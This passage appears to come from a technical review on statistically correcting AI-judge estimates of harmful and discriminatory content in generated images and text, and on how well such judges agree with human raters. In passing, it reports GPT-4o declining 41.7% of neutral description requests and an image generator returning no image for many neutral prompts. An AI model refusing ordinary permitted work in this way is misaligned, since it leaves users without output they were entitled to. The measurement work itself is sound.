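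| Method | 95% margin with 200 random human labels | Human labels needed for a margin of ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.2 points | 860 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.5 points | 2,120 |
| PPI | ±4.0 points | 820 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 points | 610 |

A researcher would get a more precise estimate by using human labels alone than by correcting this judge's output with Rogan-Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend Rogan-Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and they work out when it is more precise than human labels alone. Under their condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least 0.93 when prevalence is 10%, and at least 0.99 when it is 1%. They tested seven judges on choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition at any prevalence, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

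The gap between the methods is even larger with weak judges. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, using only 10% of the votes (40 to 50 per pair of models) for calibration. The 90% intervals for how often one model won had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. By the usual formula, the 40 to 50 human votes alone would give a width of about 0.25, so these judges added practically no precision.

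Rogan-Gladen's one real advantage is that it still works when the prevalence changes. Suppose the share of discriminatory images rises from 10% to 50% after calibration, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge now flags 32.5% of images. Rogan-Gladen corrects this to 50%, but PPI subtracts the old average error of 0.5 points and gives 32%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. PPI has a similar problem if the researcher deliberately fills the calibration set with harmful images, unless the calculation reweights them.

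A researcher who can label a fresh random sample of the images should use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is an option when only an older or deliberately unbalanced calibration set exists, provided the judge's error rates still apply to these images.

### Uncertainty from the calibration set

If a judge flags 10.5% of 1,000 images, the ordinary 95% interval is plus or minus 1.9 points. This interval reflects chance variation in which images were sampled, but not the judge's errors. For example, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that a campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 images posted by the chatbot Grok and estimated that 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children. The sampling margin for that estimate is only about 0.7 points. The newspaper's own analysis, which used two AI models and some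 manual checks, put the share showing sexualized women at 41% or more. The article gives no error rates for either estimate, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the different definitions and how much from classification errors.

For a Rogan-Gladen estimate, Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty in the flagged share, the specificity and the sensitivity:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

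Here n is the number of images that only the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful images in the calibration set. With 1,000 judged images and the calibration set of 200, the margin is 7.4 points, so the interval runs from about 3% to 17%. Running the judge on a million more images would reduce the margin only to 6.5 points. The researcher needs more human labels or a better judge to reduce it further.

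Lee and colleagues added small adjustments for limited samples and tested the resulting interval in simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 calibration labels. It contained the true value about 95% of the time, the intended rate. The ordinary interval around the flagged share almost never contained it, except at the few prevalences where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

### Using one calibration for two generators

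These intervals assume the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new images as on the calibration set. Suppose a company calibrated its judge on images from generator A, the generator in the running example, and now wants to compare A with generator B. Both produce discriminatory images 10% of the time. But the judge wrongly flags more of B's harmless images, perhaps because of their style, so its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

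The judge flags 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 15% of B's images. With the old calibration, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.55, or about 18%. The flagged shares made B look 4.5 points worse than A, and the correction increases this false difference to 8.2 points. Judging more of B's images would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Calibrating on B's own images would give the correct value, (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.50 = 10%.

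Dividing by J enlarges the false difference. The equation for the flagged share can also be written as p = θJ + (1 − specificity). If the error rates are the same for both generators, a true difference of 10 points between them becomes a difference of 10 × J points in the flagged shares, or 5.5 points here. Dividing by J restores the true difference, but it also magnifies any part of the gap that comes from the judge, by a factor of 1.8 when J is 0.55 and 10 when J is 0.1.

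Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the resulting error in B's rate:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J of the old calibration

The changes are from A to B, and θ is B's true prevalence. When harmful images are rare, a change in specificity shifts the estimate more than an equal change in sensitivity. The five-point fall in specificity raises B's estimate by 8.2 points, while a five-point fall in sensitivity would lower it by only 0.9. PPI has the same problem. Reusing A's average error would give 14.5% for B, and Fiedler shows that a version of PPI++ adapted to a shared calibration set reduces to Rogan-Gladen.

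### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two AI models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, Rogan-Gladen with a shared calibration had a larger error than the judge's raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate calibration labels for each model produced intervals that contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time throughout.

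The test on real data used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared calibration used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Gemma 3 were a new model with no labeled answers. PPI++ had the same total number of labels, split between the two models.

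The table shows J for each model and the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen | True difference | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, shared | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
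| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw verdicts of both judges favoured Qwen. The shared calibration made this error much larger. With Mistral Large as the judge, dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38 gave −33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Because that interval excludes zero, someone who saw only this result would have been confident that Qwen was better.

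Separate calibration did not fully solve the problem in biology. With Mistral Large, Rogan-Gladen gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the difference, and even with twice as many labels its intervals did not include the true value.

The difference in J between the two models was a clear warning against sharing a calibration in biology, but in math it was small enough to be due to chance. The shared calibration still gave Qwen a clear lead in math when the models were practically tied. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration, especially when the models are close.

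Raw verdicts can also give the right difference between two models by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large put Gemma 3's accuracy at 72% and Qwen's at 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The estimated gap was almost exactly right, although both estimates were nearly 40 points too high.

Fiedler's case concerns correct answers, not harmful content, so it can't show how much a judge's error rates differ between image generators. But the same arithmetic applies to harmful content, and a company that compares generators with one calibration set needs evidence that the judge's error rates are similar across them.

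### What to report with a rate

Fiedler recommends stating whether a rate is corrected and by which method, how large the calibration set was, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. Comparisons should give sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, with intervals. If J is low or differs a lot between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

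*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of this kind of reporting, though on a different subject. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers by whether the two comments made similar points. The study gives the error rates as counts from its calibration set (61 of 70 similar pairs recognized, and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones). The intervals come from redrawing both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times and repeating the correction each time. The study also states its assumption that the error rates are the same for all pairs.

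Reporting the uncorrected rate can be enough when the judge rarely raises false alarms. Dobi and colleagues normally do this, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the judge's bias is large enough to look like a real trend. They keep checking the error rates on items drawn in the same way as the main sample, because a convenient set of test cases may be easier or harder than what users see. In the running example, the judge's false-alarm rate of 5% is almost half of the share it flags, which is far over their limit.

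An adequate report on generator A would give an estimate that 10% of its images are discriminatory, with a 95% interval from 3% to 17%, based on a Rogan-Gladen correction of the judge's verdicts on 1,000 images. It would also include the judge's results on 200 calibration images from the same generator, where the judge flagged 12 of the 20 images that human raters called discriminatory and 9 of the other 180. The report should also describe the raters, because the correction estimates how many images they would have called discriminatory.

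## Comparisons with human labels on generated images

Several studies from 2026 compare AI judges' assessments of generated images with people's. Agreement ranges from no better than chance to correlations above 0.9. Most of the variation comes from what the judges had to detect and how much information the researchers gave them about it.

### Five kinds of harm in the same images

The study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues allows the most direct comparison between categories of harm, because people and AI judges rated the same 1,500 images for every category. A language model rewrote captions of news photographs into prompts for gore, sexual content, self-harm, hate or stereotypes, and the original captions served as a harmless control. Five open image generators together produced 250 images for each of the six kinds of prompt. The team averaged the raters' scores for each harm in each image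 and counted even mild cases as harmful.

Three systems scored the same images: OpenAI's moderation service, Google's ShieldGemma and Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service.

| Category | Agreement among people (Fleiss' kappa) | AUC, OpenAI | AUC, Rekognition | AUC, ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Sexual content | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
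| Hate | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

People's agreement about stereotypes was far above chance, but the systems' scores carried no useful information about which images people found stereotyped.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service have no category for stereotypes. The team instead used the highest score that each gave in any category. The test therefore measured whether high scores for violence, sex or other listed harms predict stereotypes, and there is no reason to expect that they would. The mix of images also lowers the systems' results, because most of the gore images are violent but few are stereotyped, so their high scores count as errors. By the raters' labels, 181 of the 1,500 images were stereotyped. A system that detected violence perfectly and nothing else would have an AUC of about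 0.43 for stereotypes on this set, assuming that violence is equally common in stereotyped and other images from the same kind of prompt. The observed values of 0.46 to 0.49 are therefore about what one would expect from systems that have no category for stereotypes.

The test shows what an operator gets from these systems without adding anything. Rekognition, for example, flagged none of the stereotyped images at the team's threshold of 0.5. But the test can't show how well a judge would do if given a written policy on stereotypes.

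Rekognition was right every time it flagged an image as hateful, but it found only 6.8% of the hateful images. All three systems missed some images with recognizable references to hate groups. They may have missed hateful words because generated lettering is often misspelled or distorted. The raters themselves disagreed about other images, such as one of a rally with British flags, which is hateful only if the scene implies that some people don't belong.

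Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the systems struggle because they were probably trained mainly on real photographs. That can't be the main explanation, because OpenAI's service separated violent from non-violent images very well in the same synthetic set.

Some of the low detection rates result from the threshold. OpenAI's AUC for self-harm was 0.95, but at a threshold of 0.5 the service caught only 14.9% of the self-harm images. A lower threshold would have caught many more, and OpenAI's own flags don't seem to use 0.5 for every category. ShieldGemma's result for sexual content is harder to explain. It did no better than guessing and caught 20.1% of the sexual images, while Google reports a recall of 89.7% for ShieldGemma 2 on its own test set. The gap is so wide that the version, prompt or policy probably differed, as well as the images.

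### A high AUC and a misleading comparison

Fiedler's warning about using one calibration for two models came from a test with multiple-choice questions. Figures from Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the same problem arises with image generators. In their labelled sample, raters found violence in 42 of 50 images that the generator AbsoluteReality made from gore prompts, and in 37 of 50 from another generator, SDXL. The team also ran the moderation systems on its full collection of images.

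| Gore prompts | AbsoluteReality | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Violent according to people (50 images each) | 84% | 74% |
| Flagged by Rekognition (full collection) | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Flagged by OpenAI (full collection) | 19.6% | 57.6% |

Judging by OpenAI's flags, SDXL produces violent images about three times as often as AbsoluteReality. The raters' labels cover only 50 images from each model, too few to establish that AbsoluteReality is the more violent of the two, but chance is very unlikely to explain the contrast between their labels and OpenAI's flags. If few of the flags are wrong, as in the labelled sample, OpenAI's service catches less than a quarter of the violent images from AbsoluteReality and almost three quarters of those from SDXL. Rekognition catches about 70% from each.

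So Rekognition would be the better tool for comparing these two generators at this threshold, even though its AUC for violence is lower. An AUC over a mixed set of images is weak evidence of whether a judge treats each generator's images alike. Giakoumoglou and colleagues treat the flagged shares as lower bounds on the amount of harmful content, which is reasonable for each generator separately, but they also rank the generators by these shares and call AbsoluteReality the least susceptible to gore prompts. Ranking by lower bounds can put generators in the wrong order, and here neither Rekognition's flags nor the raters' labels rank AbsoluteReality as the least susceptible.

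### Visible attributes and implied ones

*IMPLICIT-Bench* takes known stereotypes from two collections of sentences and turns each into three prompts for the same scene. One prompt leaves an attribute open ("a person sprinting on a track field"), one adds the stereotypical attribute, and one adds the opposite. The judges were two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. Their instructions named the stereotype, and they rated how strongly each image showed it on a scale from 0 to 5.

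Twelve student volunteers from the research group rated 300 of the images, drawn from 100 randomly chosen stereotypes, on the same scale. They did not know which prompt had produced which image. The judges' scores correlated at 0.76 and 0.78 with the average of the twelve raters' scores, while pairs of individual raters correlated at only 0.65 on average.

That doesn't mean the judges were better than people. As with a majority vote, averaging cancels out much of the raters' individual error, so a single rater would also match the average better than another individual. If every pair of raters has correlation r, the expected correlation between one rater and the average of k others is

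correlation with the average = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.65 and k = 11, this gives 0.79, so the judges did about as well as a typical rater. The same calculation works for different kinds of stereotype.

| Stereotypes about | Images | Two raters | One rater and the average of the others (calculated) | Qwen3-VL and the average | Gemma-4 and the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, gender, profession, age | 228 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
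| Other attributes | 72 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The judges matched the panel slightly better than a typical rater would on stereotypes about attributes that are usually visible. They did much worse on other stereotypes, such as those about religion, social class, nationality or disability. Human disagreement explains little of this drop, because people agreed with each other nearly as well on these images.

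Raters gave an image generated from the prompt "A person driving a golf cart to help someone on a resort path" an average of 4.25 for a racial stereotype, while Qwen3-VL gave it 0. According to the researchers, people noticed the racial cue in a scene with service staff at a resort. Qwen3-VL missed what the person's role implied. Another image, from a prompt meant to contradict a gender stereotype, showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. People rated it 0.42, but both judge models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, gave it 4 because they treated the trophies as a strongly masculine cue that outweighed the woman herself. Qwen3-VL put the stereotypical and opposite images in the reverse order from people in 12 of the 100 cases, and Gemma-4 did so in 16.

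The study's second group contains only 24 stereotypes. It includes racial stereotypes from one of the two sentence collections, which the researchers moved out of the visible group because a third judge, InternVL3, gave different results for them. This may have widened the gap. The benchmark also includes a stereotype only if Qwen3-VL or Gemma-4 detected a lean towards it in the neutral images, so the comparison leaves out stereotypes that both judges missed. InternVL3 had a correlation of only 0.46 with the raters on the same 300 images, so the good results don't extend to every vision-language model.

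### Whether a value is present and how strongly

Cultural values are at least as hard to see as stereotypes. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave image generators prompts such as "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". An image of a teacher leaning in to listen suggests more equal relations than one of a teacher lecturing while students raise their hands. Their benchmark covers six pairs of opposing values, including equality and hierarchy.

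The judge in this study uses several models. Three models propose visible evidence in the image for each value. Three verifiers then check whether each piece of evidence is in the image and whether it supports the value, and they can add evidence the first three models missed. The image counts as showing a value if at least two verifiers support it.

People reviewed 60 images, with three annotators for each image in the main analysis. The procedure agreed with the majority on 84.2% of 720 decisions (kappa 0.65). It found 187 of the 286 cases in which people saw a value (sensitivity 0.65) and reported a value in 15 of the 434 cases in which they did not (specificity 0.97), so 99 of its 114 errors were omissions.

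However, the annotators worked from a list of evidence that the models had proposed, and they added only 17 items of their own. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the shared list. The annotators also reviewed a second list, which models had written from the description of the scene without seeing the image. Kappa between the procedure and the human labels from that review was only 0.45.

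Agreement was much lower when the task was to compare strength. Lyu and colleagues showed three annotators and three judges 60 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt by two systems, and asked which image expressed a value more strongly or whether the two were about the same. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and their answer counted only if it was the same both times.

| Comparison of strength | Cohen's kappa |
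|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.55 |
| Two people | 0.30 |
| Each judge and the majority of people | 0.12, 0.14 and 0.30 |
| Majority of judges and majority of people | 0.15 |

A majority of people called 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while a majority of judges did so for only five. In the 30 pairs where a majority of people preferred one image, a majority of judges chose the same image 22 times. People and judges therefore differed mainly in how large a difference between two images had to be before they preferred one. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the judges share a criterion that differs from the human one.

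A majority vote among models keeps the errors they share, which is a problem for anyone who uses agreement among models in place of human labels. In this test, the judges' majority vote agreed less with people than the best single judge did.

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether such values can be recognized in an image at all. They added a visible detail to the prompts, such as a passenger in a self-driving car who grips the seat and checks a safety manual. The judges then found the intended value in 56% to 90% of the images, depending on the pair of values, compared with 17% to 51% for neutral prompts. Some misses occurred because the generator did not draw what the prompt described. For example, two systems drew a composed speaker when the prompt called for a nervous one reading from a script. The judges also missed values that were visible. Two images from the same prompt both showed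 a teacher using a ruler to fill every slot of a rigid timetable, but the judges recognized the value in only one of them. A low detection rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the generator or the judges failed.

### Checking the conditions one at a time

Results vary most on *FVH-Bench*, the set of images that are harmful because of what they make possible. Zhu and colleagues cite a child-friendly cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medication. Such an image need not look violent or hateful. The test set had 500 generated images that human reviewers confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images in the same formats.

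| Judge, given only the image | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| General policy, Qwen3-VL | 49.8% | 0% |
| General policy, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 0% |
| Separate conditions, Qwen3-VL | 80.4% | 0% |
| Separate conditions, GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 0% |

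The first five are guard models. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its Youden's J was close to zero. Much of this test concerns fraud and forgery, which its built-in policies don't cover. As with the stereotypes, the low score is partly due to this gap in coverage.

General-purpose models with a policy covering all ten areas of risk in the benchmark did better than every guard model. They did better still when Zhu and colleagues divided the decision into parts. The team distinguishes five ways in which an image can support harm, such as helping someone carry out a dangerous action or serving as false evidence. For each, the model checks three conditions:

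1. The image has the relevant kind of content.
2. The harm is substantive.
3. The way the image presents the content supports that harm.

It also checks for context that makes the image harmless, which counts as an exception. The image is unsafe if it meets all three conditions for at least one of the five and no exception applies. For a forged bank statement, the conditions might be that the image shows a financial record, that the record could deceive someone about money, and that its layout makes it look genuine. A prominent "specimen" stamp could be the exception. The method averaged 1.57 model calls per image instead of one.

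The gain was 28 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 31 with Qwen3-VL. A likely reason is that a model asked a single question can answer from its overall impression of the image, and a neat diagram or an official-looking form gives a harmless impression. But the team based its conditions on the same five types of harm it had used to create the images, and the general policy did not describe those types. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the effect of separate checks from the effect of telling the model what to look for. The gain could be smaller on harmful images that fit none of the five types.

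Finding no false alarms on 200 harmless images is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. On a service where 1% of images are harmful, that rate would make about six in ten flags wrong, even with the best judge in the table.

Only one of the ten areas of risk covers hate and harassment, so the results are weak evidence about discriminatory images. The approach could still be adapted to them. A policy might flag images that refer to a social group, attribute something demeaning to that group, and endorse the idea, with an exception for images that report or criticize it. The golf-cart picture would be hard to classify under such a policy, because judging whether it demeans the group depends on noticing what the person's role implies.

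### What the judge knows in advance

Zhu and colleagues also used judges to score how well the generators had carried out the harmful requests. On this task, the judges agreed very closely with people. Across 300 images, the average score from three models had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with the average score from three human raters, and the two averages typically differed by 0.20 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale.

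These judges had an easier task than the ones in the table. They received the original prompt and, for the scores on harm, a description of the intended harm. They only had to decide how well an image served a stated purpose, while a moderator usually has to work out what the purpose is. The researchers also picked images from across the range of scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than a set of similar images would. The high figures support using these judges to compare generators on this benchmark, but they don't show that the same models could find harmful images among ordinary uploads.

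Telling a model what to expect can also change what it reports. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) had 15 models describe 200 synthetic pictures of people, using a neutral prompt and nine others that each said the person might have a particular kind of disability. In one example, a person working in a calm, tidy office was described as "withdrawn and tense" when the prompt mentioned mental health. A language model compared the text of each neutral description with the texts written after the disability prompts. It judged that between 2.7% and 94.3% of the descriptions that followed a disability prompt added unsupported inferences, depending on the model tested. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, but it also declined to give a full description in 41.7% of cases.

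A judge that has read about an intended harm or a suspected stereotype might see it in a harmless image. Zhu and colleagues' comparison with human raters is a weak test for this error, because all 300 images came from harmful prompts. A better test would be to give the judge harmless images with a false description of their purpose.

### When no single image is discriminatory

All these judges assess one image or one pair at a time. This works for detecting a racist caricature, but it can't show that a generator draws almost every surgeon as a man. This kind of bias is visible only across many images, so the judge instead records who appears in each one, and the researcher compares the totals with some standard.

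People have to choose the standard separately, because no judge can determine it from the images. One standard could require that half of the surgeons be women, and another that the share match the actual profession in some country. The same set of images may pass one and fail the other. *IMPLICIT-Bench* states that its labels don't define a correct demographic mix.

To measure what a generator draws by default, the researchers asked a judge model which of two attributes each image showed, such as "man" or "woman", or whether it showed neither. They listed the attributes in random order and did not indicate which was the stereotype. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, 52.5% of the neutral images from the generator Qwen-Image were labeled with the stereotypical attribute and 5.4% with the opposite. The researchers had selected the prompts for their stereotyped results, so these rates are higher than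 for ordinary prompts.

The benchmark also measures how often the generator follows explicit requests, which requires no standard for a fair mix because the user states what the image should show. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, the generator followed 97% of requests for the stereotypical attribute but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype anyway in 31% of the images for the opposite requests. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every sampled image. A service that ignores requests for women more often than requests for men treats its users unequally, even if a picture of a man carrying boxes is harmless. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.4 as the judge, at 97% and 59%.

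Missing images can distort such comparisons. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral prompts and 44% of those about race. A distribution based on the remaining images describes only the requests that the system accepted.

### Inferring gender and race from generated people

To count who appears in a set of images, a model must infer gender, race or age from appearance, but these attributes often aren't visible. The table shows how often each judge in *IMPLICIT-Bench* answered "neither" for neutral images. It also shows how often the judge recognized the requested attribute in both images generated from the explicit requests for a scene.

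| Topic of the stereotype | "Neither", Qwen3-VL | "Neither", GPT-5.4 | Both requests worked, Qwen3-VL | Both requests worked, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 27% | 44% | 53% | 44% |
| Race (one of two sources) | 52% | 67% | 35% | 27% |
| Religion | 55% | 69% | 20% | 15% |
| Disability | 87% | 96% | 6% | 4% |
| Sexual orientation | 91% | 95% | 8% | 5% |

For disability and sexual orientation, a low rate of stereotyped images doesn't show that the generator avoids stereotypes, because the judge can rarely classify the images either way. The rows are also grouped by the topic of the stereotype, so they don't purely test recognition of race or gender. For example, one item under race contrasts poor and wealthy Eritreans.

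GPT-5.4 found the stereotypical attribute in 37.0% of all neutral images, and Qwen3-VL found it in 52.5%. The two judges mostly disagreed about whether an attribute was clear enough to name, and they named opposite attributes for only 0.8% of the images they both labelled. Each judge found the stereotype in 91% of the neutral images for which it named an attribute. This share varies less between judges than the overall rate, but it describes the whole set only if the unclear images would divide in the same way. If they divided evenly, the share would be about 74% based on Qwen3-VL's labels.

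Two models can agree and both be wrong. The twelve raters in *IMPLICIT-Bench* scored how strongly images showed a stereotype. They didn't name the attribute, so that comparison can't give error rates for the attribute labels. Even a small rate of random error makes a skewed set look more balanced. If 98 of 100 generated surgeons are men and the judge misreads 5% of each gender, it would label about 93 as men.

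Errors that depend on context can cause a judge's own stereotypes to be counted as the generator's. For example, a judge that gives weight to hunting trophies when it rates a picture of a woman might also treat a surgeon's gown as evidence that the person wearing it is a man. To detect this, researchers need human labels for pictures that fit the stereotype and pictures that contradict it, and they need to calculate the judge's error rate separately for each group.

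The inference also assumes that a correct label exists. Unlike a real person in a photograph, a generated person has no gender or ethnic identity that a judge could get wrong, so the label can only describe how viewers would perceive the picture. Viewers in different countries may draw racial categories differently, and a fixed list of options forces each ambiguous face into a single category. A count of "white" and "Black" faces is therefore an estimate of how a particular group of viewers would sort the images, and human raters from that group are the right reference for checking it.

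## Comparisons with human labels on generated text

In some 2026 studies, AI judges of generated text agreed with people almost perfectly, while in another they did little better than guessing. Some of the judges were better than others, but much of the gap comes from how precisely the researchers defined what to look for and how they chose the texts.

### Questions with a clear answer

Agreement with human labels was highest on a narrow form of discrimination. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gave language models scenarios with two equally qualified candidates who differed only in attributes such as race, gender or age. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer gave the better outcome to the privileged candidate, the marginalized one or neither. On 720 answers, it agreed with a human annotator 98.8% of the time (kappa 0.978). Only two of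 the disagreements were about which candidate got the better outcome, and almost all the others were about whether either candidate did.

The judge's task was easy because it only had to determine who got the better outcome, not whether that outcome was wrong. Bhargava and colleagues use equal treatment as their norm, but they acknowledge that some theories of justice would favour the marginalized candidate when qualifications are equal. The high kappa is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would recognize text that demeans a group without comparing two people.

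*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks. It started with 37 general-purpose models and five kinds of judge prompt, dropped the weaker ones in preliminary rounds, and ran 12 models with three prompts on the full test of 534 items. The items came in eight sets, including harmful behaviour (113 items), illegal activity (86) and successful attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards (34). No set was specifically about hate or discrimination. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

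That figure is the best of 36 combinations on a fairly small test, so it is probably slightly too high. A single annotator labelled the items, so there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare the figure with. More importantly, about half of the items were positive. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.96 has an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced set, but only about 0.32 if 1% of texts are harmful.

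Biskupski and Kleber also tested four guard models on the six sets about undesired content. On average, all four did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model of similar size or smaller, and the ShieldGemma models performed close to chance. As with images, many of the guard models' errors came from criteria outside their training. Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B on the four sets that matched its intended use.

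### The same judge on easy and hard criteria

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI answers to several questions about the same texts. They wrote 16 messages based on published descriptions of patients with psychosis and collected a reply to each from four chatbots, giving 64 replies. Two people and three AI judges each answered seven yes-or-no questions about every reply, giving 448 judgements per rater. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped to write the questions, but the two human raters had no clinical training, so the reference labels are not a consensus of clinicians.

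Kappa with the human consensus averaged 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but it varied widely between questions. Gemini had a kappa of 1.00 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, while the majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's delusion. Judging embellishment takes more interpretation than checking whether a reply contains a referral. With only 64 replies per question, the individual kappas are imprecise, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

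The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, but this isn't directly comparable to Gemini's 0.75, which measures agreement with a consensus the raters reached by discussing their disagreements. If each rater had prevailed in half of those cases, each would have a kappa of about 0.90 with the consensus, so Gemini was further behind them than the published figures suggest. All 16 messages also showed signs of psychosis, so the study can't be used to estimate how often the judges would raise false alarms about replies to other users.

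### Hate speech written by models

The most direct evidence on hateful text comes from *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5-mini to label 7,838 texts that language models had written about 34 identity groups. GPT-5-mini's labels matched existing human labels on 86.4% of the texts. Its sensitivity was 0.92 and its precision 0.82, so it called about 12% more texts hateful than people did. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had judged harmless, and 270 texts harmless that people had judged hateful.

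The error rate depended heavily on which model wrote the text. GPT-5-mini's labels differed from people's on 6.2% of the texts from GPT-3.5 but on 28.9% of those from OPT, an older open model. Becker and colleagues mention that some of the smaller models in their own version of the dataset produced incoherent text, and that attempts to get around safeguards led to profanity even where the content was not hateful. Either could cause labeling errors. Whatever the cause, a ranking of these models by the share of texts that GPT-5-mini flags would partly reflect GPT-5-mini's errors, the problem Fiedler described for judges of correct answers.

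They also generated a new dataset and labelled 100 texts from each of nine models by hand. The labels from the judge, GPT-5-mini, differed from theirs on 36% of the texts from OPT and on none of those from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. The perfect agreement on those two models is weak evidence that the judge can recognize hate, because both mostly refused and neither wrote anything that the judge labelled hateful in the full dataset. Adding more text from such models would raise the judge's overall accuracy without making it any better at recognizing hate.

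F1 also differed between target groups. It was 0.96 for texts about Christians, but 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. The judge may treat the groups differently, but the texts also differ, and F1 depends on how many of them are hateful. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) avoids this problem by using sentences that differ only in the name of the group.

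Becker and colleagues then used GPT-5-mini's labels to test other hate speech detectors on almost 11,000 new texts. They argue that a large dataset with some wrong labels is better than a very small one with perfect labels. But testing against these labels counts a detector as right when it repeats GPT-5-mini's mistakes and wrong when it avoids them. They could have used their 900 human labels to correct for this, with a method like those used for estimating prevalence.

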